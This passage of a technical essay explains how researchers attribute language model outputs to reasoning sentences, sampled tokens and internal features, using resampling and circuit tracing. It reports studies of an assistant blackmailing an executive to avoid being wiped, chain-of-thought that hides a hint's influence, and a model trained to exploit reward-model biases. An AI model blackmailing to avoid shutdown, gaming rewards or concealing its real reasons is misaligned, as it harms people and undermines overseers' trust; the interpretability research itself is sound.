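where p(a) is the share of continuations with S that end in answer a, and p′(a) is the share among continuations with a dissimilar replacement. The score is zero if the two distributions are the same. To judge similarity in step 2, a separate model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. Two sentences count as dissimilar if their lists are less alike than the median pair in the dataset.

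In the refund example, the filter raises the score from about 0.002 to 0.19. About 90 of 100 resampled openings would quote the policy again, so without the filter the comparison is between denial rates of 0.53 and 0.5. The filter keeps only the ten or so openings that count the days, and the comparison is then between 0.8 and 0.5. This comparison is more relevant but less precise, because an estimate from ten continuations has a standard error of about 0.13.

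The KL divergence also doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the chance of a denial. A sentence that raised it from 0.2 to 0.5 would also score 0.19. The customer would need the difference, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, to learn that the quotation had helped them.

With 100 continuations per point, the standard error is at most 0.05 for an estimated probability and at most 0.07 for the difference between two such estimates. Halving these errors takes four times as many continuations. The point just after one sentence is also the point just before the next, so the same continuations can be used for both sentences, and a completion of 150 sentences needs about 15,000. The completions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Resampling one of them at every sentence would take about 30 million tokens if the continuations were as long as the text they replaced. *Expected Reasoning-Step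 Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) reports an evaluation of 30,000 reasoning steps that used 11.52 million continuations, with 128 from before each step, 128 from after it, and 128 from after another model's replacement for it.

Sampling error makes it easy to pick the wrong sentence as the most important one in a completion. If none of 150 sentences had any effect and the outcome's probability stayed at 0.5 throughout, the largest estimated shift in that probability would still typically be close to 0.2. Testing the leading candidates again with new continuations reduces this risk.

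### Plans and routine steps

Bogdan and colleagues took ten mathematics problems that DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model, solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They analysed one correct and one incorrect completion for each. Another model sorted the sentences into eight categories, such as recalling a fact or carrying out a calculation. Sentences that set out a plan, and sentences that expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step, had the highest average importance. Calculations were the most common kind of sentence but scored lower.

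Earlier researchers had interrupted a model after each sentence and made it answer at once. By that measure, calculations matter most. One of the ten problems, which asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows why the two measures differ. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a correct answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an answer at that point misses the change because the model has not yet done the conversion. If allowed to continue, it would nearly always do the arithmetic and reach 19.

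Twenty completions from one small model are weak evidence for ranking kinds of sentences in general, but the reason plans can outscore calculations is more broadly useful. A sentence scores highly only if the answer depended on it and the model might well have written something else. This limits the method, because a step may be necessary even if it leaves the chance of success unchanged, as Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*. Their example is a long multiplication that the model can do reliably but can't skip. Cutting the completion before the multiplication doesn't remove it, because the model does it again.

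Bachmann and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct answer at many points in completions from six models, usually by sampling 128 continuations from each point. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the chance often fell sharply partway through a completion that ended correctly. This happened in 5 per cent of the correct completions for one model and 41 per cent for another. The researchers use the term "tangents" for these stretches of text, which lowered the chance of the correct answer that the model eventually reached.

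Resampling measures a sentence's total effect on what follows, including effects through the sentences in between. To find direct links between pairs of sentences, Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the network's attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the attention test on two larger models and compared the links with annotations of which step follows from which. The test predicted the annotated links no better than picking the nearest earlier steps. This counts against blocking attention as a way to map an argument, but it doesn't affect the resampling scores. The evidence is limited because the annotations record logical links, which need not be causal.

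### Forking tokens

A sentence contains many random draws, and one of them may have done most of the work. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token, using GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since overtaken. At each position in an answer, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The distribution of final answers at position t is then

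o(t) = Σ_w P(w | text before t) × o(t, w)

where o(t, w) is the distribution after token w. A forking token is one that the model could easily have replaced with another token that leads to very different outcomes. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens and cost two dollars.

In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on it almost always answered Mia Sara. Across seven tasks with 30 questions each, the share of answers with at least one such sudden change ranged from zero, for a puzzle about coin flips, to 63 per cent, for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names. Some of these changes came at unlikely places. In one arithmetic problem, the probable answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to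 add a detail that the solution didn't need.

Other forks explain little about what caused the answer because they occur within the answer itself. In a physics problem, the distribution of answers collapsed when the model wrote the first digit of its result, which had a 54 per cent chance of being 9 and a 29 per cent chance of being 8.

A fork before the answer shows a random draw that decided the outcome, even if nobody recorded the sampler noise. In the reply that began "Having looked at your order, we are", the draw between "unable" and "happy" was one of these. Resampling can confirm the explanation "the sampler happened to pick this token, and the rest followed", though it may disappoint the customer.

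The model's uncertainty about the next token can be a poor guide to where the forks are, though measuring it takes less compute than resampling. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compares two ways of choosing ten points in one long completion by an open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. Six of the ten points with the most uncertainty about the next token came after the outcome was settled, when every continuation led to the correct answer and only the wording was still open. The paper's own method, which looks for shifts in the expected answer, placed all ten points in the first 26 per cent of the text, where the chance of a correct answer moved between 0.62 and 1.

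### Ideas that come back

Removing a sentence doesn't always remove its idea, because the model may write much the same thing a few sentences later. The later sentence is a backup, like Billy's rock, so the score understates how much the idea mattered. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) introduces two measures to deal with this.

Researchers tested this kind of resampling on a scenario adapted from Anthropic research. An AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that Kyle Johnson, the new head of technology, will wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and that he is having an affair. Four open reasoning models played Alex. For each model, the researchers took 20 completions that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

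Resilience measures how hard it is to get rid of an idea:

1. Cut the completion before the sentence and generate a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that most resembles the removed one.
3. If the resemblance exceeds a threshold, cut the text before that sentence and generate again.
4. Count the rounds until no close match appears.

The stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance, uses the same KL divergence but replaces p′(a) with the distribution of outcomes in continuations where the idea never returns.

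By the basic measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important to the blackmail, but by the stricter measure they differed. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to tell Kyle by email that his affair would come out, were hard to remove and had larger effects once removed. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds and had an importance of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. If there were two outcomes at even odds, this would be a change of two to four percentage points. With 100 continuations on each side, sampling error alone would produce an average score of about 0.01, so the self-preservation scores are not evidence of an effect.

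The stricter measure resembles Halpern's method of holding a backup cause at "did not happen" while removing the main cause. It matches his definition only if the idea occurred once in the actual completion. If the model wrote the idea three times, keeping it out removes three facts together, and the result applies to the set rather than to each one.

Discarding the continuations that mention an idea, to see what happens without it, can also introduce selection bias. Suppose an investigator cuts a refund reply before a sentence about the 30-day limit and resamples the rest. Half of the continuations open with an apology and always deny the refund, and the other half open with good news and always grant it. The limit comes up again in 90 per cent of the apologetic continuations and 10 per cent of the cheerful ones, but mentioning it never changes the verdict. If the investigator discards every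 continuation that mentions the limit, only 10 per cent of the rest are denials, compared with 50 per cent of the full set. This difference would wrongly suggest that mentioning the limit leads to denials.

Cutting each continuation where the limit comes up and resampling from there avoids this error. The apology stays in place, and the denial rate stays at 50 per cent. Macar and colleagues' formula describes the selection, but their resilience procedure cuts repeatedly, which is the better experiment. Repeated cutting still forces the model into text it rarely writes. In the apologetic replies, only one attempt in ten leaves out the limit, and when a sentence takes many attempts to remove, the continuations that remain are the most unusual ones.

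### Stated reasons and actual causes

The resampling results are good evidence that writing the sentences about survival didn't lead Alex to blackmail Kyle, although someone who read them would probably conclude that it did so in order to survive. *Thought Branches* goes on to call these sentences "not a meaningful driver of blackmail" in the abstract of its conference version.

That conclusion holds for the sentences but not for the motive they express. After the sentence is removed, the context still contains the emails about the wipe and the prompt's instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to keep pursuing its goals. The prospect of being wiped could therefore drive the blackmail whether or not the model mentions it, in which case the sentence would report the cause without having any effect itself. Resampling the reasoning can't distinguish this from the case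 in which the prospect plays no part. An investigator would have to edit the emails so that nobody plans to wipe Alex and see whether the blackmail rate falls. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and warn that a model's internal representations may not match what it writes.

Explanations that a model writes about behaviour after the event call for similar caution. Researchers at Anthropic collected such explanations and found them often compelling but probably incomplete or partly wrong. They relied instead on experiments that tested whether a specific edit to the prompt changed the behaviour.

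A completion's text can also fail to mention a cause of the output. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, using résumés that were identical except for the name. The model's reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but it accepted candidates with names associated with Black women and with white men at different rates. The researchers generated 500 completions for each version of a résumé, resampled once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified made rejection more likely. Sentences that favoured a group of candidates tended to appear more often for that group, and differences in which sentences appeared statistically accounted for 77.5 per cent of the gap in acceptance rates on average.

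In the same data, correlation would be a misleading guide to a sentence's effect. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" occurs with a rejection 99 per cent of the time, but its own effect is tiny because the earlier text has already determined the answer.

### Hints that the model doesn't mention

Another experiment traced how a hint influenced reasoning that never mentioned it. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a false hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the suggested answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a completion that gave the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

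They then transplanted the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. They gave the model the first sentence of the hinted reasoning and generated 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. Since the hint was gone, it could affect the answer only through the text it had helped to produce.

The model gave the suggested answer more often as the transplanted text got longer. The researchers report that this rise was usually gradual within single completions, not just in the median over 40 questions, which would look smooth even if each completion had one sharp jump at a different place. They describe the hint as a nudge that biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Consistent with this, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of course, appeared 30 per cent less often with a hint.

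Part of the rise would occur without any hint. Bachmann and colleagues prove that among runs that end in a given answer, the average chance of that answer never falls as the text grows. Averaged over all runs, the chance stays level because increases in some runs offset decreases in others. Selecting the runs that end in the answer gives more weight to those in which its chance increased. For example, the average chance of a denial over all refund replies is 0.53 both before and after the opening. Among replies that end in a denial, it rises from 0.53 to about 0.55, although in the actual run it fell to 0.5.

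The theorem doesn't strictly cover the transplants, since the model wrote the text with one prompt and continued it with another. But Macar and colleagues selected completions that ended in the suggested answer, so we should expect some increase. A good control would be reasoning that the model wrote without a hint and that reached the same wrong answer. If its curve rose in the same way, we could conclude little about hints from the gradual climb.

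A follow-up on a personal website, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, comes close to such a control. It first found that the 47 problems in the published data included only 38 distinct questions. It then transplanted the 14B model's reasoning into two smaller models, and did the same with reasoning that the 14B model had written without a hint and that led to the correct answer. The table shows how often each small model gave the answer that the transplanted reasoning was leading to.

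| Model | Hinted reasoning: before, after | Correct reasoning: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.30, 0.93 | 0.33, 0.91 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.30, 0.77 | 0.36, 0.84 |

The correct reasoning shifted the small models' answers about as much as the hinted reasoning did. The transplants therefore show that text can carry a hint's influence to the answer after the hint is removed, but not that the hint made the text more influential. The figures for the complete reasoning are also less surprising than they seem, since the last sentences usually state the answer.

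Resampling one sentence at a time could easily miss an influence like the hint's. If 30 sentences each raised the chance of the suggested answer by two percentage points, each effect would be smaller than the standard error from 100 continuations, so no sentence would be identified as important.

### Handwritten and on-policy edits

An experimenter can write a replacement instead of letting the model choose one. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They compared the two by inserting sentences that might deter Alex from blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, came from other models, or came from the same model in a different context. They got the on-policy sentences by sampling many candidates at the chosen position and keeping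 those with the intended meaning.

Off-policy insertions barely changed the rate of blackmail, while on-policy insertions had much larger effects and, for some kinds of sentence, eliminated it. The results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario and for insertions at randomly chosen positions. Judging by the text immediately around each insertion, the model continued as if the inserted sentence were absent after about a quarter of the off-policy insertions in the blackmail scenario, compared with 11 per cent of the on-policy ones.

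One likely reason is that reasoning models correct text that doesn't fit. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stronger models often recover from incorrect partial reasoning. A handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" may have no effect because nothing in the preceding text gave a reason for doubt. Experiments that inserted such sentences and found no change may therefore have underestimated how much a model's reasoning affects its answer.

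The comparison doesn't completely isolate plausibility, because a doubt that the model produces itself may also be more specific to the situation than one a researcher wrote in advance. In the blackmail scenario, 67 per cent of the on-policy insertions visibly changed the plan, compared with 62 to 65 per cent of the others. The gap in final outcomes was much larger, and the reason is still unclear.

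### When the plausible replacement is the backup

In the refund run, the model's only alternative to quoting the policy is to write a day count. In resampling, the quotation therefore lowers the chance of a denial from 0.8 to 0.5. By this measure, the manager's note, which led to the quotation, is also a factor against the denial.

This is true of the probabilities, but the note is also a cause that made its effect less likely. Resampling doesn't detect this because the model itself generates the replacement text. When the model can't quote the policy, it counts the days, as it would have done without the note. Resampling therefore introduces the backup cause that a test for preemption has to exclude.

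The remedy, as in Fenton-Glynn's test of the note, is to delete the 30-day rule before resampling the opening. Both the policy quotation and the neutral opening are then on-policy, so comparing 0.5 with 0 shows that the quotation is a cause.

To do this, the investigator has to suspect that the rule is a backup, because testing every pair of one prompt sentence and one completion sentence would be impractical. A prompt of 100 sentences and a completion of 150 give 15,000 pairs, and 100 continuations for each would make 1.5 million. Attribution scores could shorten the list, although they too can miss a backup that was not used.

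Given everything the model had written up to the end of the quotation, the chance of a denial was 0.5. That figure is more specific to this reply than the 0.53 for the prompt. But only a replay with the recorded draws could show whether this customer would have got the refund if the model had written a day count.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) argue that resampling describes effects on a distribution, and that explaining one given text requires a more local method. Their method, AttriCoT, removes sentences from the prompt and the reasoning and measures how the probability of each later sentence changes, with its wording fixed. It needs about one pass through the network per sentence, which takes far less compute than resampling. But it shares the weaknesses of attribution to the prompt, since it scores exact wording and relies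 on text with gaps, and it never produces an alternative outcome. *Global CoT analysis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, instead looks for patterns across several hundred reasoning traces. These can explain how a model tends to approach a problem, but not why one run went as it did.

### Resampling on the seven tests

| Test | Basic importance | Excluding later repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Actuality | partly | partly |
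| Contrast | yes, with a signed difference | yes, with a signed difference |
| Redundancy | no | for repeats of the same idea |
| Route | partly | partly |
| Minimality | no | no |
| Stated chance | yes | only for continuations without the idea |
| Plausible alternative | yes | less often |

Resampling is strongest on the points where attribution to the context was weakest. It compares the actual text with text the model might have written, and the rates used to compute its score are probabilities of a specified output event. Researchers who report only the KL divergence lose some of this advantage.

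On actuality, the sentence comes from the actual run, but its score doesn't depend on how that run ended. The quotation would still have scored 0.19 even if the assistant had gone on to grant the refund. Minimality is a problem because the method tests sentences one at a time, so it can't tell whether two sentences were both necessary or whether either would have been enough. Testing them in combination would multiply the amount of resampling, which is already large.

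The route to the denial is harder to judge. Each later starting point keeps more of the steps that actually occurred, much as Fenton-Glynn's definition requires, so the method can track how the chance of a denial changes along the reply. But the quotation and the 30-day rule are both in the context when the model writes the verdict. New continuations from that point give the same rate of denials whether the network is using the quotation, the rule or both.

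## Tracing one token through the network's internal features

To find out whether the network relied on the policy quotation, the 30-day rule or both when it denied the refund, an investigator has to examine the computation between the context and the word that stated the denial. Circuit methods do this for one token at a time by looking for the chain of activations that produced the token's probability. These methods require access to the network's weights, so the company that runs the model can use them, but the customer usually can't.

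### Activation patching

Activation patching copies the numbers at one point in the network from a run on one prompt to a run on another and measures how the output changes. Suppose the customer bought the item 40 days ago, and the reply so far ends "Having looked at your order, we are". The logit for "unable" minus the logit for "happy" is 0, so the two words are equally probable. In a second prompt, the purchase was 20 days ago and everything else is the same, including the reply so far. The difference is now −2, which at temperature 1 makes "happy" about seven times as likely.

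The experiment has three steps:

1. Process the 40-day prompt and store all the activations.
2. Process the 20-day prompt, but at one position and layer overwrite the activations with the stored ones.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and see how far the logit difference moves from −2 back towards 0.

The table gives invented results for three places in the network.

| Activations copied from the 40-day prompt | Logit difference | Share of the gap closed |
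|---|---|---|
| none | −2.0 | 0% |
| the number of days, before the first layer | 0.0 | 100% |
| the last word of the reply so far, middle layer | −0.5 | 75% |
| the word "looked", middle layer | −1.9 | 5% |

The first copy closes the whole gap because the number is the only thing that differs between the prompts. The second is more informative because it shows that, by the middle of the network, most of the information about the purchase date has reached the position where the network computes the next word. Copying in the opposite direction, from the 20-day prompt into the 40-day one, tests whether the output needed those activations.

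Patching makes a clear comparison between two prompts that the shop could receive. But each test takes another pass through the network, and a model with 40 layers and a context of 500 tokens has 20,000 places to test, so researchers often use gradients to approximate the results. Patching also shows where information is, but not what the copied numbers represent or how one group of activations feeds into another.

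### A replacement model built from features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's method for drawing such connections as an attribution graph. Each layer of a transformer has attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information within each position. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Because each neuron in an MLP helps to represent many things, the method first replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce their outputs from features that are inactive most of the time.

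Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold. It can then contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstructed output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ(ℓ)

where the sum runs over the features in layers up to ℓ, aᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ(ℓ) is the vector that it writes to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference between the reconstructed and true outputs, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

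The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, had 30 million features. About 235 were active on a typical token, and the reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. A smaller research model with 18 layers had a transcoder with 10 million features and an error of 11.5 per cent. When these features replaced all of the research model's MLPs, the most probable next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so the rate on ordinary text is probably higher.

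A replacement that often predicts a different token can't explain the token the original model wrote. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model with two corrections:

- **Error nodes** supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct. If an MLP's true output in some direction is 5.0 and the features supply 4.2, an error node adds the missing 0.8.
- **Frozen attention** means that the attention weights are constants, copied from the original model's pass over the same prompt. The researchers also freeze the factors that the network uses to rescale its activations.

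The local model's output now matches the original's exactly, but the match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are right. If an experimenter switches a feature off, the error node still supplies 0.8, even though the true gap between the two models' outputs may have changed.

### Edges and pruning

With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a node s to a later node t has the weight

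A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

where w is the effect that one unit of s has on the input to t, along every path that passes through no other feature. A feature with activation 3.0 and a weight of 0.4 therefore contributes 1.2. All the edges into a node add up to its input. The graph's nodes are the tokens of the context, the active features, the error nodes and the candidates for the next token. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one has to stop there.

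Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the software takes the edges' absolute values and scales them so that those entering each node sum to 1. It then adds up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A is the matrix of scaled edges, and B gives the influence of every node on every other. If a feature supplies half of a token's input, and a word in the prompt supplies half of the feature's input, that path gives the word an influence of 0.25 on the token. The default setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output and usually removes nine in ten. One graph for an acronym had 55 nodes after this step. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that suppresses the token can rank as highly as one that promotes it, and only the original edges distinguish the two.

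People then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and merge features that play the same role. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

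In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". The graph also had direct edges from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers fixed the labels and groups and then tested the graph by changing activations in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give completions that weren't capitals.

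They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas ones had been. Next, they applied a form of activation patching to the labelled features in the Dallas prompt, suppressing those for Texas and activating those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some swaps to places other than US states also worked but needed stronger activations, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

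The swap is good evidence of an intermediate step that deleting words from the prompt could not reveal. Deleting "Dallas" would probably change the answer whether the model reasoned through Texas or used the memorised association. The swap shows that changing the Texas features can redirect the answer, but it doesn't measure how much each route contributed to the probability of "Austin". The memorised association could still have contributed much of that probability.

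### How much of the computation a graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers say even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The experiments that validate a graph are also less independent of it than they seem. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed during most interventions and clamp the MLP outputs in the layers they alter. Suppose a graph has feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Inhibiting A is almost certain to weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. The experiment therefore tests the graph mainly by showing whether C and the word also respond.

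To get clear effects, the researchers often had to push features to negative multiples of their actual values, and they usually chose the range of layers where the effect was largest. They suspect that milder changes do too little because the features capture only part of each mechanism. Such a strong intervention can show that a feature can affect the output, but the size of the effect does not reliably indicate how much the feature contributed at its actual value.

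They also switched off each feature in the graph in turn, on 20 prompts, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence scores was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be perfect agreement). The discrepancies grew with each further layer, so short paths in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

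Sometimes the features don't capture the important part at all. Haiku refused a garbled request for malicious software, but almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. The researchers could identify features related to refusal but couldn't trace where they came from.

Frozen attention causes another kind of failure. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the network attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options and does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

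Freezing attention can reverse the result of an experiment. A user had disguised a forbidden request, and Haiku complied for one sentence before writing "However" and refusing. In the graph, features marking the start of a new sentence appeared to help produce "However". When the researchers set these features to zero with attention frozen, the model mostly refused at once, without the "However", but when they let attention respond to the change, it kept complying. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two later projects that extend tracing to attention.

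Graphs also leave out inactive features, even though their inactivity can matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations but suppressed by familiar names. To explain why it answered a question about Michael Jordan, we have to mention that these features were off. The researchers found them by comparing the Jordan prompt with one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". Similarly, comparing the refund prompt with one where the model grants the refund could reveal features that would have supported a refund but stayed inactive.

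### Automatic descriptions of graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained person needs one to two hours to understand a graph, and longer to validate it. Other groups can now make their own graphs with the open-source library *circuit-tracer*, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. Much of the recent work tries to reduce how much reading a graph requires.

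In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) label a feature by how it responds to several short prompts on related subjects. A feature that always responds to "Texas" goes in the Texas group, and one that responds to whatever word comes just before "Austin" goes in a group that promotes saying "Austin". For the Dallas prompt on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they used fixed rules to sort 458 of the graph's 1,182 features into eight groups.

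To test the groups, the researchers took prompts about the other 49 states and tried to change each answer to Austin by swapping features. This worked for 40 states, compared with 38 when the Dallas features came from groups made by people and none when the features were random. Using the most influential features regardless of their labels worked for only 6, so the grouping added information that influence scores lack. The success rate was 72.8 per cent across all pairs of states, but 18.9 per cent on a similar task about painters. A swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked at a strength chosen by search, so these are rates for the best available intervention.

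Arora and colleagues automate the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B, using the network's own neurons instead of a transcoder. Their software groups neurons by which words in the context activate them and which next tokens they promote. One language model describes each group, and another predicts the group's behaviour from the description. For eight groups from the Dallas graph, predictions based on automatic and human descriptions of what activates a group correlated about equally well with the actual activity (0.77 and 0.78). Automatic descriptions of what a group promotes did better than human ones (0.81 against 0.65). Only one expert wrote the human descriptions, so this is weak evidence about people in general.

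They also report probabilities, which many graph studies leave out. Setting the neurons in the "Dallas Texas" group to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. In a second application, they used sampled replies to show that switching off or amplifying some groups changed how often the model gave harmful medical advice.

### Neurons that are enough to keep the output

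A high score in a graph doesn't establish that a feature was necessary or sufficient for the output. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for a small set of neurons that is sufficient. Its algorithm ranks neurons by their contribution in the graph and adds them one at a time, keeping each one that makes the output more stable when the prompt changes. It stops once the output stays the same under at least 90 per cent of the changes, then removes any neurons that aren't needed.

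On Gemma 2 2B, an average of 1.5 neurons was enough for a sentence-sentiment task, and 2.8 for completing factual statements. Holding these neurons fixed preserved the output in about 92 per cent of the altered prompts, compared with 31 to 50 per cent for holding the top three, five or ten nodes from the graph.

In these experiments, however, the algorithm set each neuron to 6.5 times the highest activation recorded across the altered prompts, rather than holding it at its value in the actual run. At that level, a neuron that normally has little effect on a reply might force the word "unable" into it. This makes the sets useful for controlling a model, and Yu and colleagues used the method to make the model complete English prompts in Chinese 89 per cent of the time. But the sets are much weaker evidence about what caused a particular token.

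### The probability and the draw

Even a perfect graph would end at the logits. Together with the temperature and any cut-off such as top-p, it would explain why a token had its probability given the text so far, but not why the sampler picked that token. If the sampler had drawn "happy" instead of "unable", the context and every activation before the draw would have been the same, and so would a graph of the difference between the two logits. In Railton's terms, the graph helps to derive the token's chance, and the fact that the model wrote the token is added separately.

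Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the software that scores a model's answers. Asked about top law schools, the model listed five and then told the user to call the emergency number 911 if they witnessed a crime. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from just after the list. The model mentioned 911 in 42 per cent of them and urged the user to vote, another habit that exploited those biases, in 56 per cent.

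In a graph for the first word after the list, features for the scoring biases led to features for both 911 and voting. Inhibiting the bias features reduced mentions of 911 to 6 per cent and mentions of voting to zero. This explains well why the reply changed the subject, but not why it brought up 911 rather than voting, since both were likely and the bias features supported both.

### A graph at the word "unable"

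For the refund, the useful target is the logit of "unable" minus the logit of "happy". A single logit is a worse target because a token's logit can rise while its probability falls, if its competitors' logits rise more. Suppose the graph has just two features with edges to this difference. One represents a request made too late, and the other being helpful to the customer. The numbers are again invented.

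| Node | Activation | Weight | Contribution to the logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| request too late | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| being helpful | 2.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| error nodes | – | – | −0.2 |
| total | | | 0 |

The total is 0, so the two words have equal probability. The next step is to trace the "too late" feature back to its own inputs, which add up to its activation of 3.0.

| Source | Input to the "too late" feature | Resulting contribution |
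|---|---|---|
| policy quotation in the reply | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| purchase date | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 30-day rule in the prompt | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| error nodes | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Here the network relies mostly on the quotation. Resampling could not have revealed this. If the rule's edge disappeared and nothing else changed, the logit difference would fall to −0.08 and the probability of "unable" to 0.48. If the quotation's edge disappeared instead, the probability would fall to 0.35. In the original toy example, where the rule affects the verdict only through the opening, the rule's edge would be exactly 0.

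An investigator can check these predictions by changing the activations in the original network. Deleting the rule from the prompt is a different test, because it also lets attention change. If the deletion has a much larger effect than 0.02, the rule probably influences where the network attends, which the graph leaves out.

The graph might have no edge from the manager's note to "unable". The note was still a cause of the denial on Fenton-Glynn's definition, because it led to the quotation, but the graph takes the quoted words as given. Explaining those words requires another graph, built at the point where the reply began to quote the policy.

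### Which tokens to trace

Yu and colleagues took an average of 38 seconds to make each graph with a small model, so graphing every token in a 200-token reply would take about two hours. Reading the graphs, at one to two hours each, would take a person 200 to 400 hours. Most of that work would be on tokens that had little to do with the verdict.

Resampling can narrow the choice of which token to trace to those where the chance of a denial changed. Sometimes a single token can represent the whole event. Lindsey and colleagues studied refusals by tracing the word "I", because Anthropic trained Haiku to begin them with "I apologize". This works only for a model with such a consistent opening.

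*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose tokens within each sentence of a model's reasoning. The method first discards tokens the model was nearly certain about. For each remaining token, it substitutes an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. A token's score rises with the size of these changes and with the model's uncertainty. The substitution step is needed because uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which tokens matter. To explain a denial, though, the score should measure the change in the denial rate, since a token can change a sentence's meaning without affecting the verdict.

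In the refund run, two tokens would be enough to begin with: the first word of the policy quotation and "unable".

### Joining graphs across sampled tokens

The first word of the quotation is an output of the earlier graph and an input to the later one. Between the two graphs, a random draw turns a probability into one definite word, so multiplying edge weights along a path from the manager's note to "unable" would make no sense.

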